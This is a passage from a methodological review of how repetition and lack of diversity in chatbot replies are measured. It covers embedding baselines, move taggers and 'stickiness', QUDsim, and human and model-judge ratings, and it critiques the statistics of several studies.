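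Whether 0.8 is high depends on how similar one would expect varied replies to be. The original study compared it with randomly paired replies, which mostly answered different prompts and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this baseline is far too weak. They repeated the random pairing and found a median similarity of about 0.11. One of their examples pairs a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people answering the same question in the same language would score above this baseline, however original their answers were.

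They proposed a stricter baseline, the similarity between replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. They used replies from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts, they identified different ideas by clustering embeddings, which is partly circular because the same embeddings also measure the similarity. For 15 prompts, they instead had Claude Fable 5 read 100 replies per prompt and label the main idea of each.

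| Pairs of replies | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not given | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, as Jiang and colleagues reported | Not given | 81% | 61% |

Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same prompt. But the prompt doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. That ratio is rough because the figures in the last row come from a test with a different sampling method, and their chart appears to show averages for each prompt rather than individual pairs. Those figures also describe replies by one model at a time, whereas the stricter baseline pools 43 models, so part of the remaining gap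 could be due to each model's own style.

Cosine similarity was also only moderately good at identifying shared ideas. For a typical prompt, a pair of replies that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not in about 73% of comparisons; chance would give 50%.

A second statistic in the original study had no baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to each prompt came from about eight different models on average, which they interpreted as convergence. If the models were completely separate, the number would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 replies picked at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models, so eight is closer to separation than to complete mixing. Neither figure shows what 25 varied writers would produce.

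Neither study has a human baseline, which is the largest gap. The stricter baseline uses replies by models, so it includes any style that models share. People might also converge on some prompts. For example, the comparison of time to a river goes back to ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three prompts from crowd workers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

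They reproduced the number but dispute what it means. Fifteen mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote metaphors about twelve topics, and the average similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805. This measure shows no sign that newer models have become more varied.

### The dispute over two clusters

The original paper illustrated its finding with metaphors about time. It reported "just two primary clusters", one about rivers and one about weavers, based on a chart that reduced each embedding to two numbers. In the newer replies, two numbers captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, and every clustering method Schaeffer and colleagues tried found more than two groups.

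Labelling what each metaphor compared time to gave a clearer answer. The replies had one dominant idea rather than two, which is if anything more repetitive. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the newer replies, while sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and many rarer images each appeared much less often. In the replies shared by Jiang and colleagues, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

A later version of the original paper uses more cautious wording. It describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" and calls the random pairs a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

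The labels also show how unstable an effective number can be. Some of the newer replies offered several metaphors instead of one. The effective number of ideas was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted, but 1.9 among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor. The share of replies that mentioned rivers changed much less, from 80.5% to 85.1%.

### Choosing a baseline and a threshold

An evaluator should choose the baseline before the threshold. For replies to a single prompt, the baseline should consist of replies to the same prompt that are about the same length but express different ideas. These should come from people if possible, or else from several other models. The chatbot under test cannot supply the baseline, because if it always gives the same idea, its replies contain no pairs with different ideas to measure.

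Each prompt should then have its own threshold. In the clustering version of the stricter baseline, the typical similarity of replies with different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another, and exceeded 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would count varied replies to those 11 prompts as repetitive and might miss real repetition on others.

Suppose 95% of the baseline pairs for one prompt have a cosine similarity below 0.86. The evaluator can use 0.86 as the threshold, and about 5% of pairs with different ideas will exceed it. If 40% of the chatbot's pairs exceed it, the chatbot is repeating itself far more than the prompt requires. If 7% do, the difference from 5% could easily be due to chance.

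The report should give both the average similarity and the share of replies that express the most common idea. A reader can understand and check "41 of 50 replies compared time to a river" without knowing about embeddings. The evaluator needs to decide beforehand how to count replies that offer several ideas and how narrowly to define an idea, since counting oceans and tides as the same idea as rivers would raise the share.

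Finally, people should check a sample by hand, because a model usually does the grouping. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled only 15 of their 750 time metaphors themselves and used Claude Fable 5 to label the rest. A reasonable check would use 100 pairs, half scoring above the threshold and half below. Two people would decide whether each pair expresses the same idea, without seeing its score. If they agree with the measure on 80 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Most of the pairs should be close to the threshold, where mistakes are most likely, but the agreement will then understate the measure's overall accuracy.

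### From one prompt to successive turns

Replies in a conversation answer different messages, so neither baseline for single prompts fits them. Their expected similarity probably lies between the 0.11 for unrelated prompts and the 0.70 for a single prompt, depending on how much the user changes the subject. Someone who discusses one bad manager for ten turns will get fairly similar replies from anyone. The kind of message also matters, since Stasaski found that the diversity of suitable replies differs significantly between speech acts, such as questions and requests. The best baseline is therefore a person's successive replies to the same or closely matched messages, over the same number of turns.

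The average cosine and the Vendi score ignore the order of the replies, so they cannot show when repetition began. A simple alternative is to record the highest cosine between each reply and the four before it, as with reused four-grams. This also identifies which of those earlier replies the new one most resembles.

The entailment score needs a bigger change because it rewards contradictions. A contradiction between separate answers to one message is a sign of variety, but within one conversation it may mean that the chatbot told the user to confront the manager and then told them not to. An evaluator should drop the reward and count only the later replies, or sentences in them, that an earlier reply entails. Entailment needs to be checked only in this direction, because a sentence that follows from what the user has already read adds no new information. Questions need separate treatment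 because they are neither true nor false.

Entropy over fixed clusters can be used when replies answer different messages, but one conversation is a small sample. A writer who used 20 clusters equally often would use only about 13 of them in 20 replies. The evaluator should therefore compare conversations of equal length and average the results over many of them.

NoveltyBench's definition of sameness suits conversations well because it treats two answers as the same when a user who has read one would not benefit from the other. But its classifier was trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it would need new labelled examples from successive turns. A model's score on the benchmark also does not predict how the model will behave in conversation. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in view and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro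 roughly matched the diversity of the eight people. Users seldom make that request in ordinary conversation, so the result does not show how diverse the models' replies usually are.

Even with these changes, transcript B would probably pass, because its replies concern three different troubles and no reply entails another. Subtracting the average embedding for each topic, as Ko and Geiping did in their debates between models, could remove some of the effect of the changing subject. But B repeats the act of sympathising and then advising, and measures of meaning respond mainly to what the sympathy and advice are about.

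## Detecting repeated conversational moves

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who told a chatbot they were struggling to make progress on several projects. The chatbot replied with seven suggestions. When the user wrote that this was a lot and "kind of overwhelming", it apologised and gave three more. The user rated that reply "Poor". The chatbot had responded with a list of suggestions both times, which would count as repeating a move even if the two lists had no words or ideas in common.

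To find this kind of repetition, an evaluator defines a list of moves, labels some sentences by hand, and trains or prompts a model to label the rest. The evaluator then checks the model's labels for errors and compares the moves in successive replies.

### Choosing and labelling the moves

Gueorguieva and colleagues based the ten moves in the two empathy studies described earlier on behaviours that psychologists associate with empathy. Three raters revised the list as they coded real replies. The raters then all labelled the same 100 replies (787 sentences) and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One of them labelled the remaining replies alone.

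Most of the work in coding conversational moves is writing rules for borderline cases. Under the coding guide, a general remark such as "That's hard" counts as validation, and a question that implies a recommendation counts as advice, though it may also count as questioning. By these rules, every reply in transcripts A and B contains validation followed by advice.

A fixed list of moves misses repetition of any move it omits. The raters dropped expressions of gratitude, such as "Thank you for sharing", from the list because they were rare, so a chatbot that thanked the user in every reply might escape detection. The list also covers only emotional support. An evaluator of a tutoring chatbot would need a different list, with moves such as giving a hint or checking an answer.

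The list of moves can also come from the data. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, studied people who practised giving support to a chatbot playing someone in trouble. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of 29,520 sentences and parts of sentences. This network describes each embedding using a few features from a fixed set. It produced 128 themes, which a language model described and three people arranged into a hierarchy. Such a list can include habits that nobody thought to look for. But narrow themes recur less often than broad moves, so scores are comparable only when they use the same list.

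### Training and checking a tagger

Zhan and colleagues trained ten taggers, one for each move, on top of the model Llama 3.1 8B. Each tagger takes a full reply and one sentence from it, and outputs 1 if the sentence contains the move and 0 if not. The researchers set aside some of their 3,164 hand-labelled sentences for testing. They put all the replies to a given post in either the training set or the test set, so the test posts were new to the taggers.

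Gueorguieva and colleagues instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the definitions, rules and examples. The table gives F1 scores for both methods. F1 combines the share of the tagger's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect tagger scores 1.

| Move | Example | Trained tagger | Prompted tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | How are you feeling? | 0.94 | 0.81 |
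| Advice | Definitely talk to your boss. | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Assistance | Can I do anything to help? | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Validation | You're not overreacting. | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Emotional expression | I'm so sorry to hear that. | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Empowerment | You are going to get through this. | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Self-disclosure | I've had that happen to me before too. | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Information | Flying is the safest form of travel. | 0.76 | 0.62 |
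| Paraphrasing | I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed. | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Reappraisal | That was out of your control. | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the prompted tagger was tested on different replies and had the harder task of marking the exact phrase that made each move. Both taggers did worst on reappraisal, which has few typical phrasings.

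The average of 0.80 may also overstate how well the trained taggers perform. The scores are macro F1, which normally averages the F1 for sentences that contain the move and the F1 for sentences that do not. When a move is rare, a tagger can easily score high on sentences without it. If the reappraisal tagger scored 0.95 on those sentences, its overall score of 0.59 would mean it scored only 0.23 on sentences with the move.

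The test sentences were all written by people, but Zhan and colleagues used the taggers mostly on chatbots' replies. An evaluator should hand-label a few hundred sentences from the chatbot under test and report the tagger's errors for each move separately.

Tagging errors can raise or lower a repetition score. If a tagger randomly misses a move in 20% of replies, a move that occurs in every reply will be tagged in only 80% of them. False alarms raise the score, especially when replies are long. A tagger that wrongly finds a move in 2% of sentences will wrongly find it in 4% of two-sentence replies and 26% of fifteen-sentence replies.

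### Computing stickiness

Once every sentence has its labels, the stickiness of a move T is

pairs of successive replies that both contain T / pairs in which the earlier reply contains T

Each transcript has two pairs of successive replies. Validation and advice each appear in both replies of every pair, so each move has a stickiness of 2/2 = 1.0. Both transcripts therefore get the highest possible score, although B passed the word counts and would probably pass the measures of meaning.

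To give a chatbot a single score, evaluators must combine the results for each move, and the score depends on how they do it. If validation recurs in 9 of 10 cases and self-disclosure in 0 of 1, pooling the cases gives 9/11 = 0.82, while averaging the two moves' scores gives 0.45. Pooling is usually safer because it gives rare moves less influence, but evaluators should state which method they used.

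Stickiness misses some repeated patterns. A chatbot that alternates between giving only advice and asking only a question has a stickiness of 0, even though its moves are completely predictable. Comparing each reply with the one two places earlier would reveal the pattern.

Stickiness also ignores the order of moves within a reply. To compare order, an evaluator can write each reply as a string of letters, such as VA for validation then advice, and count the edits needed to turn one string into another. Small differences mean little, because when Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters coded the same replies, their strings averaged 10.6 letters and differed by an average of 3.68 edits.

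### Chatbots and human supporters

Zhan and colleagues applied the taggers to the 1,719 chatbot replies in their 322 conversations from WildChat and SENSE-7, and to 315 human replies from 50 other conversations. They also calculated BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other.

| Supporter | Pairs of successive replies | Bigram overlap | BERTScore | Stickiness |
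|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 265 | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,066 | 0.100 | 0.860 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 228 | 0.089 | 0.858 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 103 | 0.119 | 0.860 | 0.50 |

BERTScore is nearly the same for the models and the people, but stickiness is about twice as high for the models. The moves the models repeated most were also the ones they used most. They gave advice in 64% to 89% of replies and information in 63% to 80%, but asked questions in only 25% to 34%, compared with 42% for people.

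Zhan and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that standard measures miss the repetition. Bigram overlap was four to five times as high for the models, so a simple word count would have flagged them too. Stickiness also shows which moves recur, and it would still work on a chatbot that reworded itself as thoroughly as the one in transcript B.

The human figure needs more caution because only the supporters in the 50 conversations were people, although Zhan and colleagues call the conversations human–human. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), the source of the conversations, lists the dataset as having a human supporter but no human sharing a trouble. A language model played that part, as in the later practice study. The chatbots were replying to real users who had chosen to write to them.

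The supporters were also online recruits rather than skilled counsellors. A model judge gave their replies an average of 1.98 out of 5 for validating feelings (higher is better) and 2.29 for dismissing them (lower is better). Their stickiness of 0.27 is therefore a poor target for a chatbot meant to give good support.

A different group of people might also have scored differently. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' two studies, 17% of the hired writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned the writer's own experience. The patterns in the models' replies changed less between the studies, even though the second study used newer versions of the models.

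The difference in reply length limits the comparison more than the models' age does. The human replies averaged 20.6 words, while the chatbot replies in SENSE-7 averaged 1,369 characters, or roughly 230 words, which leaves room for many more moves.

### The rate expected by chance

If a chatbot's choice to give advice does not depend on its previous reply, the stickiness of advice equals the share of replies that contain it. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of replies, so the expected stickiness of advice is 0.64 to 0.89 even if no reply influences the next.

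For all ten moves together, with shares p₁ to p₁₀, the expected pooled stickiness is

Σ pₖ² / Σ pₖ

The stickiness expected by chance is at least the average number of different moves per reply divided by ten. The human supporters used 1.97 moves per reply, so chance alone would account for at least 0.20 of their 0.27 stickiness. The single replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected from six models contained about five different moves each. If the chatbots in the support conversations also used five, chance alone would give at least 0.50, nearly all of the 0.50 to 0.56 observed.

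Reply length alone could produce such a difference. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a particular move, a two-sentence reply contains it 19% of the time and a twelve-sentence reply 72% of the time. To remove this effect, an evaluator can draw two sentences at random from each reply, calculate stickiness from those alone, and average the results over many draws.

Zhan and colleagues partly tested whether moves repeat only because they are common. For each move, they compared how often it occurred after a reply that contained it and after a reply that did not. The two rates would be equal if replies were independent. They were fairly close for people but far apart for the models, which suggests that the models' repetition is not due only to how common the moves are.

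A gap can also arise from mixing different conversations. Suppose a chatbot adapts to its users, giving advice in 90% of replies to the half who want practical help and in 10% of replies to the half who want to talk. Within each conversation, whether a reply contains advice doesn't depend on the previous reply. In the pooled data, however, 82% of replies that follow advice contain advice themselves, compared with 18% of replies that follow a reply without advice.

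Shuffling the replies within each conversation and recalculating stickiness removes this effect. If the real order scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, neighbouring replies are more alike than replies further apart in the same conversation.

These corrections help explain stickiness, but they cannot replace the raw score. In transcripts A and B, every reply contains advice, so p is 1 and the raw and expected stickiness are both 1.0. The difference is 0, and shuffling changes nothing, although the repetition is obvious. An evaluator should therefore report each move's frequency, raw stickiness and excess over chance. As with measures of meaning, the raw score needs a baseline from human replies to similar messages, and here those replies should also be similar in length.

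### Stickiness and willingness to return

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether stickiness was related to user satisfaction in the 69 emotional-support conversations from SENSE-7. After each conversation, users rated from 1 to 5 whether they would use the chatbot again. The correlation between stickiness and this rating was −0.287 (p = 0.017), so users were somewhat less willing to return after conversations with more recurring moves.

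The relationship is weak and uncertain. Stickiness accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking of the conversations (the squared correlation), and with 69 conversations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.49 to −0.05. Of the eight correlations, only this one had a p-value below 0.05. If there were no real relationships and the eight tests were independent, at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower would still occur about 13% of the time. Stickiness also correlated negatively with the other three satisfaction ratings, between −0.155 and −0.177, but these are not independent evidence because people who like a chatbot tend to rate it highly on everything.

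Even a reliable correlation would not show that repetition drove users away. Suh and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four chatbots for at least five conversations. Some of the 69 conversations may therefore come from the same person, so a harsh rater with a repetitive chatbot would count several times. The chatbots' average reply length also ranged from 651 to 1,827 characters. Length affects stickiness and may correlate with other differences in quality.

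A single bad reply could matter more than repetition. Among users aged 26 to 55, getting at least one reply they rated as poor lowered willingness to return by 0.86 to 0.97 points. A chatbot that misunderstands a problem may get the same complaint again and answer it with the same moves. The misunderstanding would then cause both the repetition and the low rating.

The result is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly gives users either a more repetitive or a less repetitive version of the same chatbot, with replies of equal length and quality. It is too weak to determine how large a penalty for repetition should be.

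### Comparing the questions that replies answer

Long replies can also resemble each other in how they develop a subject. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu et al., 2025) measures this using "questions under discussion", the implicit questions a text answers as it goes along. Two stories about different secrets have a similar structure if both explain what the secret is, then why the government hid it, then what would happen if it came out.

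To compare two documents, GPT-4o divides each into segments, removes names and other specific details, and writes one or two questions that each segment answers. It then looks for sentences in the other document that answer the same questions. If Q is the set of questions from segment i of one document, and A_q is the set of sentences in the other document that answer question q, the similarity of segment i to segment j of the other document is

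(1 / |Q|) × Σ |A_q ∩ segment j| / |A_q|, summed over the questions in Q

For example, if one question has four answering sentences and three are in segment j, the similarity is 0.75. The method repeats the calculation in the other direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two values, which is low unless both are high. For values of 0.75 and 0.50, the harmonic mean is 0.60. Two segments match if the similarity exceeds a threshold in both directions.

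The researchers checked the matches against human judgements on 3,584 pairs of segments. QUDsim had an F1 of 0.38, only slightly better than the 0.36 from the much simpler method of asking GPT-4o mini to rate structural similarity. The cosine similarity of embeddings had an F1 of 0.29. The task is also hard for people, since the segments that two annotators chose as answers overlapped by only 56% on average.

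Namuduri and colleagues used the method on ten texts by people and 90 by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which have all since been replaced. The models reused structures even when the prompt changed. Gemini wrote one story in which the head of NASA tells the president that the Earth is flat, and another in which the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. The plots were nearly the same, though neither prompt required that plot. Obituaries by people for different subjects were less alike in structure than the models' obituaries, but with only ten human texts, the size of that difference is uncertain.

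QUDsim has been tested on whole documents, so an evaluator would need to validate it again on chatbot replies. It could work for long answers with several paragraphs, or for detecting repeated plot beats in role-play. The result on replies as short as those in transcript B would depend on how general the questions were. All three replies answer "What could the user do about the problem?", but only one answers "How could the user sleep better?" QUDsim may also miss a closing question that a chatbot asks every time, because the method looks for sentences that give answers. A move tagger would catch that habit easily, since questioning is the move it detects best.

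## Asking people and model judges about repetition

An evaluator has to ask people, or use a model judge in their place, to find out whether anyone would notice repetition or mind it. A high stickiness score or a low Vendi score does not show this. The answers depend on how much of the conversation the rater sees and on what the question mentions.

### Wording the question

| What the rater sees | Example question | What it leaves out |
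|---|---|---|
| One reply | How good is this reply? | Any likeness to other replies |
| A reply and the conversation before it | Does this reply needlessly repeat an earlier one? | Habits too mild to fault in any one reply |
| A whole conversation | How repetitive was the chatbot? | Which replies repeated what |
| Two conversations side by side | Which chatbot repeats itself more? | Whether either one is acceptable |

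*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) found that human raters can entirely miss a lack of diversity. Model judges have the same difficulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that scored order-taking chatbots one turn at a time. In one conversation that the judge passed, the user asked to confirm an order the chatbot had proposed three turns earlier, and the fault was visible only when those turns were compared. The judge also had no suitable label for such faults, as its only option was "brand voice". A judge of repetition therefore needs both the conversation history and a label for repetition.

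What raters mark as repetitive also depends on how the label is defined. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) had raters mark each reply yes or no for 16 behaviours. A reply was redundant if it "inappropriately repeats information presented earlier in the dialogue". A rater might not mark transcript A's "That sounds really hard" as redundant, because it contains hardly any information. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) used a broader label for a chatbot that needlessly repeats "the same point, phrase, or idea". Neither definition mentions conversational moves, so a rater using either one could reasonably leave transcript B unmarked.

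A fuller question would name each kind of repetition and ask for the evidence before the score:

"Read the whole conversation. Copy out each passage where the chatbot repeats one of its earlier replies, and give the numbers of both replies. Say whether it repeats wording, an idea, a layout or a way of responding, such as sympathy followed by advice. Leave out repetition that the user asked for. Then rate from 1 to 5 how much the repetition would bother you if you were the user."

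The evaluator can check the copied passages against the conversation, which is impossible with a score alone. The last sentence separates the amount of repetition from how much it mattered to the rater, who may mark eight passages and still give a low score for annoyance.

### Ratings of more and less repetitive chatbots

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the few experiments that varied repetition deliberately. The researchers built 28 versions of a small chatbot that differed in repetition, question-asking, use of rare words and relevance to the user's last message. More than 100 crowdworkers tried each version in a six-turn conversation, then answered eight questions about its quality. Other crowdworkers talked to a person instead.

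The repetition question was "How repetitive was this user?" The answers were "Repeated themselves over and over" (1), "Sometimes said the same thing twice" (2) and "Always said something new" (3). To vary repetition, the researchers lowered the probability of any word that would complete a bigram from the chatbot's earlier replies.

| Version | Bigrams reused from earlier replies | Avoiding repetition (1–3) | Engagingness (1–4) |
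|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 46.9% | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Weak penalty | 19.7% | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| Medium penalty | 4.6% | 2.84 | 2.91 |
| Strong penalty | 0.8% | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| Reuse banned | 0% | 2.82 | 2.96 |
| People | 4.7% | 2.90 | 3.31 |

The crowdworkers noticed severe repetition and enjoyed those conversations less. Below about 5% reuse, however, the repetition ratings hardly changed. With about 100 raters per version, the difference between 2.82 and 2.90 could easily be due to chance. The reuse figures also come from a separate set of test conversations, so they only approximate what the raters saw. A three-point question like this can identify a severely repetitive chatbot, but most current chatbots would probably get similar scores near the top.

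The rise in engagingness is good evidence that people dislike repetition, though some of it may have come from other changes the penalty caused. In the test conversations, the version with no penalty asked a question in 81% of its replies, compared with 49% for the version with the strong penalty. Replies from the strong-penalty version were also more closely related to the user's messages.

Raters were far more tolerant of a repeated conversational move, in this case asking a question. One version asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, yet only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. It scored 2.76 for avoiding repetition, just below the 2.89 of a similar version that asked questions half the time. The task was to get to know a stranger, which invites questions, and See and colleagues expected people to be less patient in ordinary conversation. Six turns may also be too few for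 the habit to become tiresome.

### Comparing two conversations

Some raters are harsher than others. If rater j adds a personal bias bⱼ to every score, chatbots A and B receive

q_A + bⱼ and q_B + bⱼ

where q is the score without the bias. The difference between the two scores is q_A − q_B, so asking one person to compare two conversations removes the bias.

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, turned this into a standard method. A rater reads two whole conversations side by side and chooses between the chatbots, ignoring the people talking to them. The researchers limited how many comparisons each rater could make and asked for a short written reason. Each rater's first comparison was a test between a weak chatbot and a person, and the researchers excluded anyone who preferred the chatbot.

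They also tested 13 wordings. For interestingness, 86.7% of raters agreed when asked which of two speakers was more interesting if one was interesting and one boring, but only 69.6% agreed when asked which was "more boring to talk to". For engagingness, the wording with the highest agreement, at 87.5%, was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) later reused it word for word. However, each wording had only about 20 answers about a single pair of conversations, so even the gap between 86.7% and 69.6% could be due to chance.

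Side-by-side comparison can reveal differences that ratings miss. In See and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that used rarer words scored 3.06 for interestingness, while the version it was based on scored 2.96. When other raters compared conversations from the two versions, 84.1% found the one with rarer words more interesting.

But none of the 13 wordings asked about repetition, and a general preference is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues compared how engaging seven chatbots were, including See and colleagues' repetition-controlled version. That version had matched people on avoiding repetition, but it came last and raters preferred people to it 67% of the time, so it evidently had other faults. An evaluator who wants to know about repetition should ask which chatbot repeats itself more, and ask about overall preference separately.

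Raters who compare single conversations also cannot see habits that recur across conversations. When talking to itself, one of the seven chatbots opened nearly every conversation with "Hello, how are you doing today?" A rater who read only one of those conversations would have seen an ordinary greeting.

### Can people recognise a known level of variety?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, controlled the variety within sets of replies and then tested raters on them. The sets included the crowd-written Reddit replies that Stasaski and Hearst later used to test their entailment score. To make each low-variety set, a writer took one reply from their own varied set and reworded it five times. Other people rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set.

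The researchers correlated the ratings with whether a set was meant to have high or low variety. Because half the sets were of each kind, even perfect ratings with no ties would give a correlation of only about 0.87. People scored 0.85 on story endings, compared with 0.77 for the best automatic measure, and 0.78 on completions of a three-word prompt, compared with 0.68. On the Reddit replies, people did only slightly better than the best automatic measure.

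On Reddit replies that a model generated at different temperatures, distinct-n reached 0.89, while people's ratings reached only 0.81. Software is therefore the better choice for counting repeated words, and people are most useful for judging repeated meaning.

Tevet and Berant also drew practical lessons from their trials:

- Raters gave varied sets low scores when the replies were poor, so the final questionnaire asked about quality first and then told raters to ignore it.
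- Raters wrote a reply of their own before judging, to make sure they had read the context.
- Sets of more than ten replies were too hard to judge.
- Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair in it, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.74, and cost $360 instead of $1,120 for 200 sets. The pairs came from smaller sets, however, which may explain some of the difference.

Raters also had trouble separating one aspect of variety from another. When asked to rate only variety of form in the Reddit replies, they gave ratings that still correlated with variety of content at 0.56. The sets may also have differed somewhat in form, but an evaluator who asks for separate scores for wording, ideas and moves should expect the scores to overlap.

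In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), a language model's diversity ratings agreed with those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time. Both this test and Tevet and Berant's used sets of answers to the same prompt, so neither shows how well people or models recognise repetition between replies to different messages.

### Long conversations and tired raters

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people judge replies from a negotiation exercise. At each of 23 points in the conversation, participants saw a reply scripted by a human and one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, and chose the better one. They later rated both.

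Ratings of the human-written replies rose as the conversation went on, while ratings of the model's replies fell. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the model lost 0.029 points per turn relative to the human author, or about 0.64 points from the first exchange to the last. The model's share of the preference votes showed no significant trend, though most participants preferred the human-written reply at 20 of the 23 points in the conversation.

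Participants rated the replies for naturalness, interest, fit with the conversation, clarity and use of background facts, but not for repetition. The model's ratings fell relative to the human author's on all five. Repetitive replies could explain this decline, but a general loss of coherence could explain it just as well.

Lu and colleagues had learned from a pilot that judging all 23 pairs in one session could tire people, so each participant judged only 11 or 12. Dividing a conversation this way is sensible for rating quality, but it can hide repetition. Suppose raters read a random passage of w consecutive replies from a conversation of N replies. Away from the ends of the conversation, the chance that the passage contains both of two matching replies d places apart is

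(w − d) / (N − w + 1)

and it is zero when d is w or more. With passages of 20 replies from a conversation of 200, a rater has a 10% chance of seeing both of two neighbouring replies that match, and a 6% chance if they are ten apart. No rater would ever see both if they were 20 apart. A model judge that scores a conversation in 20-turn pieces has the same problem.

The evaluator can instead use software to find the most similar pairs of replies from anywhere in the conversation, by counting shared four-grams or comparing embeddings. People can then judge those pairs with a few turns of context. Adding some randomly chosen pairs lets the evaluator estimate how much repetition the software missed.

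Training makes raters more consistent. Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns each, about 15 of which were chatbot replies. Before labelling redundancy and contradictions in them, raters practised on three conversations with known answers and saw an explanation of each mistake. They qualified only if they made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last practice conversation.

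It is appropriate to train raters to judge whether a reply repeats an earlier one, but not how much the repetition matters. People differ in their tolerance for repetition, and an evaluation should record those differences. Jiang and colleagues found similar differences in taste among raters of open-ended replies. To keep such differences from favouring one chatbot, each rater should judge every chatbot in a random order. See and colleagues, whose raters did not all judge the same versions, used a statistical model to adjust for harsh and lenient raters.

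### How well model judges detect repetition

The most direct test comes from *MEDAL*. Mendonça and colleagues generated conversations between eight chatbots and simulated users, then selected 600 in six languages. Trained annotators and 12 model judges marked whether each conversation contained any of eight faults, including repetition.

The model judges detected repetition nearly as well as people did, and much better than they detected a lack of empathy or common sense. But in a significance test in the same study, both sets of human annotations beat the best judge on every fault except unintelligible text. Human performance is also a fairly low standard here, because annotators agreed on repetition in just over 74% of cases, compared with an average of 89% across all the labels. If each annotator had marked 30% of conversations as repetitive at random, they would have agreed 58% of the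 time. In interviews, several annotators attributed their disagreements to personal opinion.

The study probably makes judges look better at finding repetition than they are. Mendonça and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to choose conversations with faults, so their sample overrepresented faults that a model could detect. Newer models have since replaced the judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may do better.

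A judge can also agree with people overall but not on the chatbot replies being evaluated. Lu and colleagues compared the participants' ratings with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.519 across all replies and 0.632 for the human-written ones, but −0.001 for the chatbot replies. There were only 23 chatbot replies, so the true correlation for them could plausibly be as high as 0.4. After the judge received six randomly chosen examples with human ratings, the correlation across all replies rose to 0.659. The examples came from the same conversation, so the improvement might not carry over to other conversations.

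*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about a document. One conversation in each pair had one flaw in one turn. To get credit, the judge had to choose the better conversation and identify the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The seven types included self-contradiction and forgetting an instruction, but not repetition.

Weak judges tended to give the same diagnosis whatever the flaw. The weakest overused the label "evasion" by 41.6 percentage points. Tang and colleagues tried four rewritten prompts, with added hints, rules or reasoning steps, but none brought Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They therefore recommend changing the judge rather than rewording its instructions. They did not try giving it rated examples, which had helped in the role-play study.

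The results also depended on which model had written the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second at judging its own conversations but seventh at judging Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third on its own conversations. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but both conversations in each pair came from the same model, so preferring its own style would not help a judge choose between them. The models may instead be better at finding the kinds of flaws they produce. Either way, a judge's accuracy on one chatbot's conversations may not hold for another's.

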